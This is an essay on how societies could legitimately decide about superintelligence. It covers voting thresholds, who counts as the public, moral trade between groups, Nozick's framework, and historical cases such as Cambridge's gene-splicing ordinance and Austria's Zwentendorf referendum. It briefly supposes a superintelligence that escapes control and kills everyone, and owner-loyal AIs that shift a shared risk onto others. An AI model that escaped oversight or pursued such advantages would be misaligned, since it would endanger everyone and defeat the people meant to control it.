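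They think the best argument for democracy is that it prevents illegitimate coercion, but that argument depends on four claims. The first is that an AI's values can coerce its users at all. If your assistant refuses to buy meat, you can use another or go to the shop. It coerces you only if it has become the standard way to shop. The second is that such coercion would be unjustified, which is hard to be sure of if morality is so uncertain. Experts could also claim to justify the coercion by giving each moral theory a probability and choosing the rules with the best expected result.

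The third claim is that a democratic process would justify the coercion. But somebody has to choose the voting rules first, and people may reject those rules. What everyone accepts may also be too little to guide an AI, and adding more would bring back the coercion. The fourth claim is that experts couldn't prevent the coercion themselves. Steingrüber and Baum think experts might be able to, by making sure that people can always choose among AIs with different values. They conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them, with safeguards against monopoly.

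Steingrüber and Baum's objection to the fourth claim works well for shopping assistants but fails for superintelligence, because people who dislike the risk can't avoid it by choosing another product. So the Statement has a stronger case for giving the public a say than there is for most of the AI systems they discuss.

### Who has to prove their case?

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that enforcing the ban would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz replied that the alternative, building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, isn't a nice policy to sign either. Each thought the burden of proof lay with the other. A reader of Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions.

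*Public Justification* explains that many liberals put the burden of proof on whoever interferes with someone else's freedom. Both opponents and supporters of a ban on developing superintelligence can use this presumption. A ban would interfere with researchers, who are now free to continue. But a company that builds a dangerous system interferes with everybody it endangers, and nobody has built a superintelligence yet. So the default could be either continued development or a world without superintelligence.

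A rule that requires unanimity protects the default, whatever it is. If the 64% who supported a ban in the institute's poll voted for one and everyone else voted against it, the ban would fail.

| Votes needed | "Should the state ban superintelligence?" (64% yes) | "May companies build it?" (36% yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Ban | Ban |
| Two-thirds | No ban | Ban |
| Unanimity | No ban | Ban |

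Simple majority rule treats both options alike, which is one of the conditions in May's theorem, so the wording of the question doesn't affect the result. Under either of the higher thresholds, whoever writes the question decides the result.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock denied that majority rule was special. As the required share of votes rises, a group is less able to impose harmful decisions on its members, and under unanimity it can't do so at all. But agreement also takes longer, because each holdout can demand concessions. They argued that a person choosing a constitution should pick the threshold that minimizes the combined total of the harm from imposed decisions and the effort of reaching agreement, and should set it higher for decisions that could hurt the losers badly.

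This reasoning leaves out the harm people suffer when a group fails to act. The political theorist Brian Barry imagined five passengers in a railway carriage with no sign about smoking. Requiring unanimity doesn't help them, because they would first have to agree on whether smoking is allowed by default. Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that majority rule gives people the best chance of getting their way if they don't know which side they will be on. His result assumes that being stuck with an unwanted status quo is as bad as suffering an unwanted change.

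That assumption is doubtful for superintelligence. The Statement has a threshold for lifting the ban but none for imposing it. If 64% is enough to show public support for a ban, then 64% in favour of superintelligence should presumably count as strong buy-in, unless there is a reason to treat the two decisions differently. Irreversibility is probably such a reason, because governments can lift a ban but might never regain control of a superintelligence. Ball's worry weakens this argument, since an enforcement body with unchecked power could also be hard to remove, and the deaths of people waiting for a cure are irreversible too. A ban that lapsed unless legislators renewed it would meet part of his objection.

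### Who is the public?

A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because someone has to decide that beforehand. One common answer is to include everyone the decision affects. Gabriel and his colleague Laura Weidinger take this view in *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, published in Nautilus, and add that people would have to be consulted repeatedly because their views will change. For superintelligence, this would mean including everyone in the world. The American poll would then represent only about 4% of the people entitled to a say, and concern about AI varies widely between countries.

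Even a world vote would need a rule for counting. One vote per person would give India and China about a third of the total between them, while one vote per state would give Tuvalu as much say as either. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted uses neither rule. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and few parties would need to agree to change the terms. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under threat of sanctions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on practical grounds. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

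Theories of legitimacy disagree about whether a treaty on advanced AI can be justified to someone who had no vote on it, such as a Kenyan farmer. A Rawlsian could defend the treaty to her if its terms were ones she could reasonably accept. Waldron's argument gives her no reason to accept it, because nobody counted her view. If she complied only because her government feared sanctions, she would be resigned to the treaty without consenting to it.

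Future people can't vote under any rule. According to *Public Justification*, most theorists also exclude them from the public to whom decisions must be justified. David Gauthier, who based morality on bargains for mutual advantage, limited the public to people capable of cooperation, which excludes future people because they have nothing to offer us. Rawls tried to include them indirectly by imagining people behind a veil of ignorance who don't know which generation they belong to. A government could also appoint someone to speak for future people, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, but they can't dismiss a commissioner who gets their wishes wrong.

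Both sides of the dispute over the Statement can appeal to future people, who would lose everything if humanity died out and might lose a great deal if a ban became permanent. Gabriel warned against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices we now condemn. This is a reason to leave our descendants able to overrule us. Under a ban, they would have that ability only if the body enforcing it allowed them to end it.

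## Could people with different values share the future by compromise?

Ruth and Tomas may never want the same future, but they might be able to divide the future between them. One part could have the new kinds of mind Ruth wants, while another stays familiar for Tomas. They would only need a bargain that both prefer to no bargain, even if their moral views never converged. The society here is the whole world, but the same reasoning applies to two friends.

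*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that people can make only because their moral views differ. In its opening example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, while her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the poor and he will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets the other to do something that seems much more important.

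Opponents can trade too. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, their gifts would mostly cancel out, so they could agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Donors to campaigns for and against an AI pause could do the same. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match gifts to the Republicans with gifts to the Democrats and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of election law.

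### Dividing a hundred regions

The gains from compromise could be far larger if people ever settle space. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagine a compromise that gives two groups nearly everything they want. Most people would turn the Milky Way into an ideal version of ordinary life, and a minority who want as much happiness as possible would take all the other galaxies within reach.

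A smaller example shows why. Suppose people have 100 regions to divide. Tomas's group gets 99 points from its first region and only one more from the other 99 combined. Ruth's group gets one point from each region.

| Outcome | Tomas's group | Ruth's group |
|---|---|---|
| A fight with even odds, where the winner takes everything | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 50 regions each | 99.5 | 50 |
| 1 region for Tomas's group, 99 for Ruth's | 99 | 99 |

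The 1 to 99 division nearly satisfies both groups, and both prefer it to fighting. But Tomas's group does very slightly better with 50 regions. If Tomas's group already owned 50, Ruth's group would have to offer something extra, such as a promise to keep its new minds far from Earth. Ord calls this a side payment, and it can persuade a party to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse.

Trade works much less well when both groups want the same thing without limit. If Tomas's group also got one point per region, every region it gained would cost Ruth's group a point. The groups could still look for a use of the regions that suits both, as people who want bliss and people who want wisdom might agree to create beings who have both. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect mixture would at most double what each of two such groups could get from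 half the resources. A single mixture is also unlikely to suit a hundred groups.

Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

Unlimited wants of this kind seem rare today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that they may become more common once people are rich enough to satisfy all their ordinary wants. Some might then want more galaxies just to outdo a rival. Tomas's group might accept one region now but hold out for fifty later, so the timing of a bargain could matter a great deal.

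Trade can also fail because one side objects to what the other does in its own regions. Suppose Tomas's group thinks that Ruth's new minds shouldn't exist anywhere, and loses two points for every region they occupy. The 1 to 99 division then gives Tomas's group 99 points minus 198, or −99. A fight gives it an even chance of 100 or −200, which averages −50, so it would rather fight. But if it objects only to how Ruth's group treats these minds, it could offer something in return for better treatment. A small offer might be enough, since Ruth's group may not care much how the minds are treated.

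### Can the parties trust each other?

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat. She could check up on him now and then, or they could both deposit money that a cheat would forfeit. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which is much harder to check, and Paul may not know himself.

Both problems would arise in bargains over AI. A company might offer to delay a new model in return for a tax break. Inspectors could verify the delay, but they might never learn whether the company had already planned to wait because the model wasn't ready. Paying people to stop also gives others a reason to start. In Ord's example, a man starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that made things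 worse.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make binding contracts possible and negotiation very easy. These changes may help people divide galaxies, but they would come too late to help people decide whether to build superintelligence.

### Who gets the better deal?

Several deals may be better for everyone than no deal, so the parties still have to choose among them. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing, now known as Nash bargaining. Each side's gain from a deal is its score for that deal minus its score if there is no deal. The rule selects the deal for which these gains, multiplied together, give the largest product.

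The rule favours deals that give everyone a real gain, because the product is zero if one side gains nothing. It also avoids comparing how strongly different people want things, which causes a lot of trouble for voting rules. If Tomas's group doubled all its scores, every product would double and the same deal would still win.

But the result depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. Suppose both groups now get one point per region, and a fight would ruin 20 of the 100 regions.

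| What happens without a deal | Tomas's group gets | Ruth's group gets | Nash bargain (Tomas's group to Ruth's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight with even odds | 40 | 40 | 50 to 50 |
| A fight that Ruth's group would win three times in four | 20 | 60 | 30 to 70 |
| A fight with even odds, after which Ruth's group would also wreck much of what Tomas's group had left | 15 | 35 | 40 to 60 |

In each case, both groups get their default score plus half of what they save by agreeing. The stronger side therefore gets more, even though nobody fights. Power matters less when one side is easily satisfied. In the original example, Tomas's group would still get its one region even if Ruth's group would win nine fights in ten, because Ruth's group loses so little by giving it up.

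In a negotiation over AI, as under a unanimity rule, people who like the default, meaning what happens without an agreement, have an advantage. If companies will otherwise carry on building, people who are happy with that have little need for a bargain, so they can demand a lot before accepting one. The Kenyan farmer who had no vote on the AI treaty has little to offer or withhold, whatever the default is. Nash's rule would keep her from ending up worse off than the default, but it wouldn't correct any unfairness in the default itself.

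### Threats, bans and concentrated power

The last row of the table shows why people make threats. Ruth's group threatens to do damage that would also lose it 5 points, and it gains 10 regions without carrying out the threat.

A threat can also exploit the other side's moral concern. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. If he agrees, she uses them for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse by his values than it would have been without her.

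Even rare threats could be disastrous if people carried them out on a large scale. Terrible things may take fewer resources to create than equally important good things, and many people think suffering counts for more than happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied the problem closely. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. Threats seem to me the weakest point in the case for dividing the future through trade, because the technology that makes promises binding could also be used to make threats binding.

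A majority can also prevent a good bargain without threatening anyone. If 60% of voters mildly disliked Ruth's new minds, they could ban those minds everywhere, including in regions the majority had no use for. Each person has one vote regardless of how strongly they care, so the ban could pass even though the minority would lose nearly everything it wants.

Vote trading can soften this. Ord gives the example of a senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. Ordinary voters also traded votes in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, through websites that paired people in safe states with people in closely contested ones. In 2000, a Nader supporter in a contested state could vote for Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. The swap gave Gore a vote where it might change the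 result, while Nader still got a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal, but a secret ballot makes them hard to verify.

If only a few people hold power, the bargain will include few moral views. Tyler John makes a related argument in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), that giving everyone a say is a kind of moral hedging because it reduces the chance that a single mistaken theory will control everything. That is a good reason for people unsure of their own values to share power, though it will appeal less to those who feel certain.

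### Three ways to live without shared ends

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *A Framework for Utopia*, wanted people to sort themselves into communities instead of dividing territory permanently. He imagined that anyone could create a world and that its inhabitants could leave to create their own. No monarch could keep exploiting his subjects, because they would create the same world without him. In practice, this would mean many communities that people could join if admitted and leave if they wished.

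A community could ban books, or require equal sharing as a kibbutz does, so long as it didn't force its way of life on outsiders. Nozick thought nobody was likely to design the best society in advance, so people should try many and abandon the bad ones. Only people who want to impose their ideal would have to reject this framework. Those who hope to persuade everyone to share their ideal could support it, as could those who just want a place to live by their own.

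Freedom to leave a community protects people less than it seems to, as Nozick recognised. Moving is expensive, and a community may hide the alternatives from its members. If it changes its rules, telling someone who has spent half her life there to leave is much harsher than telling a newcomer not to join. Nozick suggested that people could ask for a contract that compensates them for such changes.

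In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes an earlier stage, which he calls viatopia, where society hasn't chosen a final destination but is well placed to reach one close to the best possible. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, MacAskill thinks people with different aims could agree to seek scientific knowledge, material abundance, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. They would also keep a wide range of futures possible and improve how they make decisions. The long reflection is one version of this, and he suggests that Nozick's framework could be another.

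*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports his comparison with the American Constitutional Convention, which he thinks fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment. A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, objected that if "we" were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it. This objection is a little hasty, because agreeing on which options to keep open is easier than agreeing on a destination. But such an agreement would need enforcing, as the long reflection would.

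In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and focus more on how to live with it than on where society should end up. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a patchwork quilt. The patches are communities with their own values, and the stitches are the norms and institutions that let them live together, such as traffic laws, courts and habits of compromise.

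Shared rules can hold a society together even if people dislike them. Someone may obey a court because she thinks its procedure is valid, because she benefits from the system, because she fears punishment, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues want many overlapping authorities, so that no one group can dominate the rest. This is probably the most realistic of the three proposals, since it describes how diverse societies already work. But it accepts obedience that rests only on fear, and people who obey only out of fear are resigned to the rules and haven't agreed to them.

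### When one community endangers everyone

Suppose Ruth's community wants to build a superintelligence on its own land. All its members consent. They think there is a 1% chance that the system will escape their control and kill everyone on Earth, and they consider this a risk worth taking.

The freedom to leave doesn't protect Tomas, because he can't move anywhere safe from the risk. Nozick noted that real communities, unlike his imaginary worlds, "impinge upon one another" and so need ways to settle disputes. He held that his framework was equivalent to a minimal state. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, such a state would stop communities from attacking one another and protect people's right to leave, but the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denied that the framework was equivalent to a minimal state. Ruth's project gives one reason to doubt that it is. The state would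 have to decide whether imposing a 1% risk counts as an attack, then inspect enough laboratories to enforce its decision. Nozick's method of trying communities and abandoning the bad ones also can't work if one community's failure kills everyone.

Viatopia handles the case better, because MacAskill's list includes a very low risk of catastrophe. His more exact definition helps less. It requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, and a single 1% risk would hardly affect that. But if 100 communities each took an independent 1% risk of destroying the world, the chance that everyone survived would be only about 37%, even though each community could truthfully call its own project fairly safe. Some common limit has to apply to all of them, and MacAskill leaves open who would set it.

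Leibo and colleagues discuss two obstacles to compromise. The first is getting enough people to start. Nearly everyone may want to prevent extinction, but any actual plan requires deciding what burdens are acceptable and who will bear them, and some cultures put sacred values above survival. The second is free-riding, since a community that ignores the rules still benefits when others obey them. Leibo and colleagues call for monitoring and sanctions, but overlapping authorities may not be enough here. If any one authority could approve Ruth's project, she would only need to find the most lenient one.

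Communities that live side by side, whether villages or rival groups of states, therefore need common rules for projects whose failure would endanger them all. The rules could leave religion, family life and most uses of AI to local choice. They would still have to set a maximum risk, give outsiders a way to check it, and let somebody stop a project that exceeded it. Ruth and Tomas can't each have their own level of risk. Nor could Ruth's group settle the matter by paying Tomas's, because a third group would face the same danger and get nothing.

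Funding safety raises a similar problem. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people value for moral reasons and that benefits all of them no matter who funds it. One of its examples is reducing existential risk. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and care a thousand times as much about a private project as about a shared one. If they all switch to the shared project, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it instead of one galaxy's worth of their private project, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own values. But each would do better still by keeping their own galaxy for their private project while the others switch.

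This is an argument for spreading power widely without splitting the world into millions of independent territories. Governments have usually funded shared projects by taxing people. The essay started from the hope that superintelligent AI would let people fund them through voluntary contracts, but found it surprisingly hard to see how. A person could even alter her own mind to stop valuing a shared project, and then refuse to pay for it.

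### Would anyone want an AI that compromises?

The people who own AI may also be unwilling to accept these schemes. Whatever others do, a person usually gets more of what she wants from an AI that serves only her. Companies sell what customers will buy, and an assistant that kept interrupting its work to promote a worldwide compromise would soon lose customers to one that didn't. A company or ruler strong enough to ignore everyone else would have even less reason to share control.

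This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on each AI to pursue everybody's values. It is a weaker objection to moral trade, because a loyal AI can bargain for its owner. Ruth's AI could seek 99 regions and Tomas's AI could seek one, and they would reach the same deal. Loyal AIs would be worse at controlling a shared risk. Each would look for ways for its owner to benefit from a dangerous project while others bore most of the danger, so the rules would have to bind the owners as well as their AIs.

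Even selfish owners may prefer such rules to a race, at least for a while. If five equally matched companies raced for control of everything, each could expect a fifth of the total on average, minus whatever the race destroyed. An equal division would give each a fifth without the damage. Once one company pulled ahead, it could expect more from the race and so demand more in any bargain. A company that expects to take the lead therefore has a reason to delay negotiations, while its rivals have a reason to start them now.

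## How have societies decided about earlier technologies?

Societies have made binding decisions about disputed technologies before, and the side that lost has usually obeyed. Most of these decisions were made by individual countries, and one was made by a city. Some have lasted for decades, while others were reversed once a new majority took office.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Leading researchers asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to draw up voluntary safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued official guidelines in 1976,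 but these bound only institutions that took its money.

People who lived near the laboratories had no part in this. In June 1976, when Harvard was planning a special facility for the work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople, according to MIT's transcript, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous classes of experiment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium.

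The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, wrote that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he feared antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He picked ordinary residents instead, whereas later citizens' assemblies, such as Ireland's on abortion, chose their members by lot. The board included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and Cambridge Day reports that none of them had done biological research. Accounts of the board's size range from seven to nine members. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they jointly recommended that the research go ahead, with some conditions beyond the NIH's.

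On 7 February 1977, Cambridge's city council voted nine to none to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It also banned the most hazardous experiments, created a committee to visit laboratories, and set a fine of $200 a day.

Mayor Vellucci had wanted a complete ban. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported that he voted for the ordinance only after his own amendment failed, and that he filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. He also asked Senator Edward Kennedy for a congressional investigation. He hadn't changed his mind, but he left the law alone and took his case to another elected body, which is about as much as a democracy can expect from someone who loses a vote.

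The council had agreed on a rule and a way to supervise it, and the rule could change with the evidence. The ordinance covered the NIH guidelines "or any amendment thereof", and the city's committee could approve experiments that the NIH moved to a lower risk class. The epidemics that people feared never came, the NIH relaxed its rules, and Cambridge became one of the world's main biotechnology centres.

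But a city can't control what happens outside its limits. Councillor Barbara Ackerman, who supported the research, said that scientists who couldn't do it in their labs would do it "in their basements in Belmont", the next town.

### Two referendums on nuclear power

Austrians voted at a much later stage, when the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was ready to start. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against starting it, a margin of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64.1%. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes how the main parties accepted the result within days. That December, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power, although nearly half the voters had voted to start the plant.

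The vote was an imperfect measure of opinion about reactors. Polls had predicted a clear majority in favour. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the conservative opposition declined to campaign for a plant that most of its politicians supported. Bayer thinks this probably decided the result, because many people in conservative strongholds didn't vote. Müller, in *Austria*, calls it a "party competition accident".

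Public opinion moved back in favour of the plant, and in 1980 the trade unions led a fairly successful petition in support of it. But both main parties had said that only another referendum could overturn the first, and the government's last attempt to arrange one failed in March 1985. The owners agreed to liquidate the company that month, according to Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *After the referendum*. The plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or just over €1 billion. According to Bayer, the controversy ended only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Parliament put the ban into the constitution in 1999.

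Austria's narrow decision on a single measure held long enough for the losing side to change its mind, though without Chernobyl the country might well have started its nuclear plant.

Austria's ban on nuclear power couldn't remove the danger from reactors abroad. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) reports that Chancellor Sebastian Kurz failed to persuade neighbours including the Czech Republic and Slovakia to close their reactors. State kindergartens in Vienna routinely ask parents for permission to give their children iodine if there is a nuclear accident.

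Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Voters chose among three options, known as lines, and turnout was 75.6%. The official results are in Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980).

| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates | Use at most 12 reactors, then phase them out as jobs and prosperity allow | 18.9% |
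| Line 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | The same, plus energy conservation and public ownership of power stations | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party, Communists, Christian Democrats | Add no reactors and close the six in service within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | | 3.3% |

In Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, none of the three options, called lines, won a majority, and none would have kept nuclear power for good. On paper, 96.7% of voters chose a phase-out. Yet *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026) treats the result as a technical victory for supporters of nuclear power, since 58% chose one of the two slow options. Line 1's voters presumably preferred Line 2 to Line 3, and Line 3's voters presumably preferred Line 2 to Line 1, so Line 2 would have beaten either rival alone. There was therefore probably no majority cycle, but Line 2 set no date for closing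 the reactors.

Sweden's parliament chose 2010 as the deadline for phasing out nuclear power. In 1988 it decided to close the first two reactors in 1995 and 1996, a decision that the energy minister called "irrevocable". A cross-party agreement scrapped those dates in 1991, and parliament abolished the 2010 deadline in 1997, according to *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned power company Vattenfall. Sweden did close the two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1* notes that they stood 20 km from Copenhagen and that Denmark was strongly anti-nuclear. In 2009 the government gave up the phase-out. By June 2026 the state had decided to take a 60% stake in a company that plans three new reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026).

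Austrians voted on one power station, which has never started up. Sweden's 1980 vote was about a goal thirty years away, and the voters couldn't bind the later parliaments that would have to carry it out. A referendum in favour of "safe AI by 2040" would probably have the same weakness.

### A line at fourteen days

British rules on embryo research dealt with a more obviously moral dispute. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for IVF and embryo experiments. Its sixteen members included a social worker and a theologian, and they disagreed mainly about embryo research, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. People who think an embryo has the moral standing of a child can't accept any destructive experiment on it, while those who think it is only a cluster of cells may see little reason for limits.

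The committee didn't try to settle this. Its 1984 report, quoted in New Statesman (2000), turned directly to "how it is right to treat the human embryo". The report recommended allowing research until 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime after that. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traces the choice of limit to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The members based it on the primitive streak, a structure that appears around 14 days after fertilisation, after which the embryo begins to form the body's main axis.

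This was an incompletely theorised agreement, and not everyone joined it. In April 1990 about a third of the MPs who voted supported an amendment that would have banned all embryo research. It lost by 171 votes, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. Warnock believed that setting an exact number of days had persuaded Parliament. In an interview at 94, excerpted by BioEdge, she called the 14-day cut-off "the only reason it managed to get through".

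The 14-day limit has lasted 36 years, but for most of that time it did not restrict scientists, because until about 2016 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long. Many biologists now want to study the next two weeks, when organs start to form and many birth defects arise. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) found a strong case for extending the limit to a maximum of 30 days.

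An ethics body recommended that the UK extend its limit on growing human embryos in the lab to 30 days. Its review took 18 months and drew on discussions with 110 members of the public, according to a Chinese news report, *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026). The chair of the working group said a fixed limit had done a great deal for public trust, but people also supported a longer one for the sake of health. They were less willing to accept 56 days, and Parliament may not accept even 30.

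The Christian Institute, which opposes all such research, called the proposal a moral outrage. Its supporters have had to obey a law whose basis they never accepted, and the first serious test of the limit has led to a proposal to double it. They could fairly ask whether a 30-day limit would last any longer once scientists could reach it.

Britain can enforce the limit because laboratories need licences, though it can't stop a researcher from moving abroad. Other countries have adopted the same or a similar limit. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that a US government report proposed the limit in 1979 and that, although Congress never made it law, scientists still use it as a guide.

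### Genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for "GM Nation?", a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. It included more than 600 meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Just over half of these respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. But anyone could take part, so people with strong views turned out in large numbers. A representative survey found that a much larger share of people were undecided.

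The debate also had no power to decide anything. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize under strict conditions, and its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got the result they wanted without the two sides agreeing on anything, even the purpose of the debate.

In a binding vote on 27 November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, with a majority in every canton. The government had opposed it. The moratorium didn't cover research or imports, and the authorities could enforce it within the country because fields are easy to inspect. A temporary ban is also easier for the losing side to accept. But parliament kept renewing this one, and by the end of 2025 it had lasted twenty years. A short pause on AI could be extended in the same way, so people asked to vote for one should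 probably consider how they would feel about a long pause.

### The Collingridge dilemma

According to Bayer, more than half the people around Zwentendorf favoured the power station in the first half of the 1970s, and over 30% were indifferent. Hardly anybody wanted to stop it then, when stopping it would have been cheap. The plant was finished by the time a majority wanted to stop it.

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and other parts of the economy depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

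Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Societies can sometimes abandon a technology after it is established, as when Austria wrote off a finished power station and governments took lead out of petrol after decades of use. They can also sometimes set a limit before they know a technology's effects. Parliament could forbid scientists to grow an embryo to three weeks without predicting what they would learn from it.

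Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The Cambridge council did roughly this when it stopped the riskiest experiments while the board met and then adopted rules that could be loosened or tightened. If it had waited for proof of harm, it would have had to wait for an accident.

Both halves of the dilemma may apply to AI at once. Many companies already depend on current systems, so restricting those would be disruptive, while nobody knows what much more capable systems will do. People may have little or no time when they understand the danger and can still easily avoid it.

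### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

All these decisions come from rich democracies with courts that people mostly trusted, so they make agreement look easier than it is in most societies. AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that make agreement harder.

One is speed. Cambridge went from its first hearing to a law in under eight months. Britain took eight years to go from Warnock's appointment to an Act of Parliament, and the Nuffield review alone took longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents. If he is even roughly right, a Warnock-style inquiry into frontier AI would finish too late unless a moratorium came first, and the moratorium in Cambridge passed by one vote.

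Private ownership matters too. Most early gene splicers worked at universities and needed public money, which gave the NIH leverage over them. The scientists who called for caution in 1975 mostly had no company to protect, whereas the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for competing firms. Governments can override owners. Zwentendorf's owner sought about 7.2 billion schillings for what it called an expropriation, but a ruling published by JUSLINE found that the ban hadn't violated its property rights. AI companies have far more at stake, though, and they employ many of the experts a regulator would need.

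Rivalry between states is the difference that worries me most. Austria could replace the electricity it gave up by generating it in other ways or buying it from abroad, and the Czech Republic gained no power over Austria by running reactors. A country that stopped frontier AI development alone might fear that its rivals would gain a lasting military and economic advantage. It would also remain exposed to accidents abroad, as Austria does. None of these decisions required hostile governments to restrain themselves together, so their success is evidence that people within one country can agree but provides little evidence about global agreement.

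AI also has far more uses than a reactor. Austrians could vote yes or no on Zwentendorf because a power station does one job, but a vote on "AI" would have to cover cancer research, schoolwork and weapons at once. A vote on one step, such as very large training runs, makes more sense. A cap on the computing power used in training could work like the 14-day rule for embryo research, as a definite number that people could accept without agreeing about the moral standing of machines. But the primitive streak appears at about the same age in every embryo, while developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and people would argue about it again each time.

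AI is in some ways harder to inspect than crops or nuclear reactors. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, while nobody can hide a field of maize for long. Inspectors can measure a reactor's radiation, but they have no equally reliable way to measure everything a model can do.

In other respects AI should be easier to control than gene splicing was. Ackerman's scientists could have worked in a basement, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Only a few companies do it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply of chips, a kind of control no government ever had over bacteria or seeds. That is why the treaty drafted by Scher and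 colleagues relies on tracking chips.

Companies can also change or withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own servers, whereas the unused power station at Zwentendorf is still standing.

These advantages apply mainly to building and hosting frontier systems, and they may not last. Once a developer publishes a model, people can run it on far less hardware than its training required. As training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to build systems as capable as today's best. A limit that depends on watching a few companies and chip factories would therefore be easiest to enforce now, while people still disagree about whether they need one.

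## When is an AI future imposed on people?

A country that never agrees on a limit for AI will still have a future with AI, because companies keep building it while people argue. Many people will dislike that future, but a decision isn't always imposed on the people who dislike it. Mayor Vellucci of Cambridge, for example, never came to support gene splicing, but he had a vote on it, and a later council could have repealed the city's ordinance on it.

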